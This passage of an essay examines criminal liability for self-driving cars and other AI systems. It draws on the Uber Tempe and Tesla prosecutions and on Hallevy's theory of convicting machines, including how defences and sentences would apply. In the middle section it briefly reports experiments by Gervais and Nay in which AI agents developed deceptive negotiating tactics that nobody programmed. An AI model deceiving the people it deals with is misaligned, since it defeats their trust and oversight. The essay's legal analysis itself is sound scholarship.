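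But Gless and colleagues think the second answer would be unfair and would drive useful machines off the market. In 2014, 3,377 people died on German roads, mostly because of human error. If self-driving cars reduce that number and give elderly and disabled people more mobility, society benefits and should bear some of the risk. They would therefore lower the duty of care. A producer would have to use the best available technology and meet testing and monitoring duties much like those in Gless and Ligeti's later proposal for the EU. If its car still killed someone unexpectedly, the producer would not be guilty, and the person killed would be considered the victim of "a socially accepted risk".

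The argument depends on the cars being safer, which Gless and colleagues could only assume in 2016. It also places a heavy burden on victims, who may never have agreed to the trade-off. Still, society already accepts many deaths from ordinary cars without prosecuting the people who build them, and it would be odd to demand perfection only from safer cars.

The argument would not have helped Uber much. Its car was still a prototype, so most of the public benefit lay in the future. The fatal risk also came partly from known design choices, such as disabling the emergency braking, rather than from unexpected behavior the car had learned. Gless and colleagues would keep liability for preventable errors of this kind.

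### Armed drones

Negligence matters less when the vehicle is an autonomous weapon. In 2020, a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, may have attacked targets in Libya without a data link to its operator. If such a drone killed civilians because its software mistook them for soldiers, prosecutors might consider charging the war crime of indiscriminate attack. But Bo writes that a programmer's negligence is not enough for a war crime. Some international judges have accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking the risk, but lawyers still dispute whether it is enough at the International Criminal Court.

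The first branch of Hallevy's natural-probable-consequence model therefore fails for war crimes. A programmer whose careless mistake in a weapon kills twenty civilians might not be guilty of any international crime, even though a programmer could be guilty of negligent homicide for a similar mistake that kills one pedestrian.

### Whom have prosecutors charged?

The best-known prosecutions so far have been of the person in the driver's seat. In 2019, a Tesla in California ran a red light and killed two people in another car while on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest and received probation.

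Texas prosecutors brought a similar case in the summer of 2026. On 19 June, a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, near Houston, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver, who was delivering food, told police the car was in Full Self-Driving mode, Tesla's more advanced assistance system. According to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), he said he had changed the music on the touch screen and eventually "passed out". The car reached 73 mph, more than twice the speed limit, and nobody touched the brake in the last minute. Police found no alcohol or common street drugs in his body. Tesla disputes his account, and one of its executives said the driver had overridden the system by flooring the accelerator.

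Chen (2026) reports in *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman* that the federal road safety agency is also investigating, and its findings could matter a great deal for liability. If the driver pressed the accelerator, the software may have had little to do with the death. If the software set that speed on a residential street, a prosecutor could reasonably ask whether Tesla should have foreseen it. The driver could still be guilty, since he had a duty to supervise the car, but manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness. If he lost consciousness, the prosecution would have to prove that he had consciously ignored a serious risk beforehand.

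In Tempe, Los Angeles and Katy, prosecutors charged the person who was supposed to be watching, not the company that made the driving system. Bo sees the Tempe case as typical of a wider tendency to blame users rather than developers. Drivers are easier to prosecute because a phone record or a cabin video can show what one person was doing, while a case against a developer may require years of engineering records. But prosecutors don't have that option when a robotaxi has no driver.

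## Could the vehicle itself be convicted and punished?

Suppose a driverless taxi runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, and investigators find that nobody at the company was careless. Schultz (2025), in *Personhood, Crimes and Criminal Liability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, asks who has the guilty mind in such a case. Schultz thinks autonomous systems destabilise doctrines that rest on human intent and voluntary action. Hallevy thinks the doctrines can stay as they are, because under his direct liability model the taxi itself can have the guilty mind.

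### The case against a car

A prosecutor would start with the external element, which Hallevy thinks a machine can easily meet by moving its parts. His example is a robot that swings its hydraulic arm into a bystander. A car that accelerates into a crossing is similar, and failing to brake when the law required the car to stop would also meet this element. (The driving examples in this section are illustrations.)

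Kızılırmak (2025) does not accept this. *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, which deals mainly with German law, concludes that a machine cannot "act" in the legal sense. On that view, the case against the taxi ends here, and a court can only consider the people behind it. The dispute is about what lawyers mean by an act, so evidence about the car would not settle it.

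Hallevy next considers knowledge, which he defines as receiving factual data through the senses and understanding them. Cameras and other sensors receive the data. He treats the software's analysis as understanding because advanced algorithms are meant to imitate human cognition, and he thinks the two processes are not very different. On his account, a car whose software correctly labels a pedestrian knows that she is there.

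If the software labels her wrongly, as Uber's did in Tempe, the car arguably lacks that knowledge, and the prosecutor would have to rely on negligence. Hallevy allows for that, but a court would still need something to compare the car with, such as a careful human driver or another company's car, and the choice might well decide the case.

Hallevy holds that intent requires an aim that something should happen, and that software meets this requirement if it has a goal and takes steps to reach it. This would rarely support a murder charge against a self-driving taxi, whose goal is to deliver its passenger. Intent would be much easier to show for a drone instructed to destroy a target.

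Under the Model Penal Code, an American model statute that Hallevy cites, a person knowingly causes a result if they are aware that it is practically certain. A car might meet that test if it swerved onto the pavement to avoid a lorry after calculating that it would almost certainly kill a man standing there, even if hurting him was not its goal.

Hallevy accepts that software may lack love, hatred and jealousy. He thinks this matters little because few offences, mainly hate crimes, require an emotion.

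But his definitions are very broad. Adaptive cruise control measures the distance to the car in front, analyses it and acts to keep a gap, so on a loose reading it has both knowledge and a goal. Charney's complaint that Hallevy sets no minimum level of capability is therefore serious. Hallevy's 2010 article lists five attributes of an intelligent entity: communication, knowledge of itself, knowledge of the world, goal-driven behaviour and creativity. The list can't serve as a threshold, though, because he says that creativity is unnecessary for guilt. His best reply is probably that each offence sets its own threshold through the mental element it requires. A court would still have to decide when processing data becomes understanding it.

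Gervais and Nay (2026) offer him some help with that in *The Phantom Agent*. They point out that courts have always inferred intent from conduct and circumstances, and describe legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility. In their experiments, AI agents kept pursuing their objectives despite repeated failures and developed negotiating tactics that nobody had programmed, some of them deceptive.

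Yet Gervais and Nay reject Hallevy's conclusion. They treat such behaviour as evidence of what the people who deploy these systems ought to expect, and they don't think it gives the machine a guilty mind. They see criminal intent as a basis for blame, so a system that nobody can meaningfully blame cannot have it, however purposeful its behaviour looks.

### Insanity, infancy and a computer virus

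If a car can be a defendant, it should have the defences that other defendants have. Hallevy thinks defences that depend on the situation, such as self-defence and necessity, apply with no change. His example is a police robot that obeys an order to make an unlawful arrest. If the order was not obviously unlawful, the robot is no more guilty than a human officer would be. The car that swerved onto the pavement could perhaps rely on necessity in the same way.

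Other defences depend on the offender's condition and need some adaptation. The law excuses young children partly to protect them from the criminal process and partly because they can't tell that what they are doing is wrong. Hallevy doubts that the first reason applies to machines. He counters the second by saying that most AI algorithms can analyse what is permitted and forbidden.

Hallevy treats insanity more cautiously, and raises the possibility that a malfunction that damages an algorithm's analysis could count as a kind of insanity. A computer virus could similarly count as intoxication. A car with a corrupted perception system might then have an insanity defence, and a hacked car might have an intoxication defence.

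These defences could excuse most of the cars that a prosecutor would want to charge. A car that kills because of a malfunction may have an insanity defence. If the car was working exactly as designed, its makers are the more natural defendants. That leaves cars that learned a dangerous habit nobody could have foreseen, and a court might consider that a malfunction too.

### Sentencing one car in a fleet

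Hallevy adapts punishments to AI systems in three steps. He asks what a punishment means for a human, how it would affect an AI system, and which practical measure would have the same meaning for the system. He believes that most common penalties can be adapted this way. The table lists his results and illustrates what each would mean for one taxi in a fleet whose cars all run the same program.

| Penalty | Hallevy's version for an AI system | One taxi in a fleet |
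|---|---|---|
| Death | Delete the software that controls it | Every other taxi still has a copy |
| Imprisonment | Take it out of use for a fixed period | The company loses one car's fares, and the program goes on driving elsewhere |
| Suspended sentence | Record the sentence and apply it after another offence | A court must decide whether a crash by a different taxi counts |
| Community service | Make it work for the public | The company provides free rides |
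| Fine | Take its money if it has any, or else its labour | The fares belong to the company, so the company pays |

It is difficult to identify the offender. If it is the individual taxi, deletion achieves little, because a technician can quickly reinstall the same program. If it is the shared program, deletion stops every car in the fleet. This would protect the public from a common flaw, but the company could release a new version that differed by a few lines, and a court would have to decide whether the new version was the same offender.

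Kızılırmak points out that software can be split, combined and multiplied in ways a person cannot. Gervais and Nay think punishing an AI agent after the event is ineffective because the agent can move into other instances.

Hallevy acknowledges part of this problem when he says that a suspended sentence works only if the state can fully identify the particular entity. Kızılırmak reports a proposal to register each "electronic person" under its own number, much like a company. For taxis, the register would have to cover software versions as well as vehicles, and somebody would have to decide how large an update must be to create a new offender.

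Even with a perfect register, it would be unclear what the sentence is for. Hallevy justifies deletion as a way to prevent further offences, and fleet-wide deletion would certainly do that. But a regulator could get the same result without a trial by withdrawing the fleet's authorisation. Suspended sentences are harder to justify. Hallevy says they work the same way for humans and machines because they exist only in the records, but a human offender knows about the record and fears prison. Unless the driving program takes the record into account, the sentence can't deter it.

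Fines and community service would at least affect the company that owns the vehicle. That seems unfair if the company did nothing wrong, and if it did do something wrong, the state could fine it directly.

### How far the comparison with companies goes

Hallevy generally answers that the law has dealt with such difficulties before. A company has no body to lock up, and lawyers once asked how anyone could punish it. According to Hallevy, courts applied a penalty unchanged where they could, as with fines, and adapted it where they could not. He adds that people feared companies much less once the criminal law covered them, and he thinks fear of AI has a similar cause. He finds no substantial legal difference between companies and AI and asks why the law should treat them differently.

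The comparison with companies fails in countries where companies cannot be convicted. Kızılırmak explains that German law allows only administrative fines against them, on the ground that they cannot be culpable. He also notes that corporate offences usually concern money or pollution, which makes them a poor guide to killings. That objection has less force in Britain, which has an offence of corporate manslaughter.

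A more important difference is that companies act through people. Kızılırmak argues that a company's legal status rests on relationships that lead back to humans, while software can affect the world without human involvement. Hallevy's defenders have a partial answer. Hu (2019) notes in *Robot Criminals* that American courts have held organisations liable for offences even when no individual representative was culpable.

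But punishing a company makes practical sense because people inside it can respond. Directors who receive a large fine can dismiss a manager or pay for better testing. A driving program has no directors, and the people who could improve it work for a company that a court can already punish. Gervais and Nay therefore take the corporate comparison as a reason to examine the organisation that deployed the system, which seems the better lesson. The history of corporate crime supports Hallevy's claim that the law can treat something that isn't human as an offender, but it gives little reason to treat a driving program as one.

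### Can a car deserve blame?

Gless and colleagues reject punishment for robots because a robot cannot see itself as morally responsible or understand retribution, the punishment an offender deserves for a wrong. Deleting a taxi's software may make the streets safer, but on their view the taxi can't grasp that anyone is condemning it. Kızılırmak agrees that deletion and reprogramming do not function as criminal penalties, because current software cannot comprehend a sanction.

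This objection is irrelevant under Hallevy's theory, because liability requires only the two elements of the offence. A defender could add that courts regularly convict people who feel no guilt.

But those people usually still understand that the court is condemning them. The law also excuses many defendants who could not understand that their act was wrong, which suggests that moral understanding matters more than Hallevy allows. His claim that algorithms can tell the permitted from the forbidden doesn't fully answer this objection, because a car can obey a rule about red lights without any idea of why it would be wrong to kill the person crossing.

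Language models now talk fluently about right and wrong, so critics can no longer argue that machines are unable to do so. Kızılırmak remains sceptical but admits that progress between 2020 and 2025 made him reconsider his position. He expects that it may soon be nearly impossible to tell a machine's imitation of human thought from the real thing. Critics must therefore argue that nothing in the machine understands the words, and courts have no agreed test for understanding.

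### Is there a reason to do it?

Hu is much more sympathetic to robot liability, but she makes one deeper criticism of Hallevy, which is that he doesn't test whether the reasons for having criminal liability apply to robots. Even if a robot met every definition in the criminal code, there might still be no point in convicting it.

Hu proposes liability only for "smart robots" that can make significant moral decisions, can communicate those decisions to humans, and are permitted to act without immediate human supervision. A robotaxi clearly meets the last condition. It is much less certain whether its choices between braking and swerving are moral decisions, and whether it could communicate them as such.

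If the conditions hold, Hu expects robot liability to give courts an offender when no human is sufficiently at fault. She thinks it might also help identify guilty humans and encourage people who deal with robots to police themselves. Like Hallevy, she would not let the robot's guilt excuse its makers, trainers or owners.

The case for trying the taxi looks weak on these grounds. An accident investigation can find the responsible people without putting the car on trial, as federal investigators showed after the Tempe crash. Kızılırmak accepts that manufacturers might fear the bad publicity if a court convicted one of their robots, but he thinks it better to hold the responsible people liable. He also worries that a convicted machine would become a scapegoat for those people. Hallevy's rule that the machine's liability is added to theirs, and doesn't replace it, is a good answer in law, though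 a jury that had convicted the car might be more lenient towards its maker.

### Positions in between

Giannini surveys this debate in *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. She calls Hallevy a "believer" and groups him with Hu among the "expansionists". She places Lagioia and Sartor, and Abbott and Sarch, among the "moderates".

Lagioia and Sartor accept that AI systems can have the attitudes that matter for the mental element. But besides the external and mental elements, they also require the cognitive capacities needed for responsibility. Hallevy denies this further requirement, so the two sides could agree about everything the taxi did and knew and still disagree about whether it was guilty.

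Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, begin with the cases that trouble Hallevy, in which an AI system causes serious harm and nobody can identify a criminal behind it. They consider punishing the system when it acts autonomously and "irreducibly", meaning roughly that its conduct can't be traced to a person's crime. They base the case for this on corporate liability, strict liability and the rules courts already use to attribute one party's state of mind to another. Punishment might deter the people who make and use such systems, and would express society's condemnation of the harm. Abbott (2020), in a chapter of the same title, says quick theoretical arguments cannot rule out punishing AI.

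Abbott and Sarch take Hallevy's theory seriously but decide against punishing AI. They argue that it could be costly and would require radical changes to the law, whereas Hallevy claims that existing law is enough. They prefer modest changes to the offences that apply to people, together with wider civil liability.

### Has any court tried a machine?

No legal system seems to have made a vehicle or its software a criminal defendant. A car is a named party in some American cases, such as *One 1958 Plymouth Sedan v. Pennsylvania* (1965), but these are forfeiture cases, in which the state tries to take property connected with an offence and does not have to prove that the car had any mental state. Swiss police once seized an art project's shopping bot, along with the illegal drugs and other goods it had bought online, but the authorities did not prosecute the bot.

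In 2017, the European Parliament recommended considering a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. Kızılırmak explains that the status was meant to give victims someone to claim compensation from, which is a matter of civil law. The EU's expert group on AI did not support the idea, which has since been shelved.

Gervais and Nay would close the gap by holding the people and companies behind the system liable. A company that puts a powerful system into a dangerous setting without adequate safeguards, knowing that it may behave unpredictably, could be guilty of recklessness even if nobody foresaw the particular harm. If it deliberately avoided testing the system under stress, a court could treat that as a sign that the company knew of the risk. They also suggest carefully drawn offences for creating an unjustifiable danger, even if nobody is hurt. The trial over the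 driverless taxi would then be about the decision to put it on the road.

They mention a development that might complicate this. In several American states, an AI system can lawfully run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Suppose such a company owned the taxi and the taxi's software ran the company. Prosecutors would have a defendant that the law already recognises and that could pay a fine from its fares. But American courts normally base a company's guilt on offences by its employees, and this company might have no employees.
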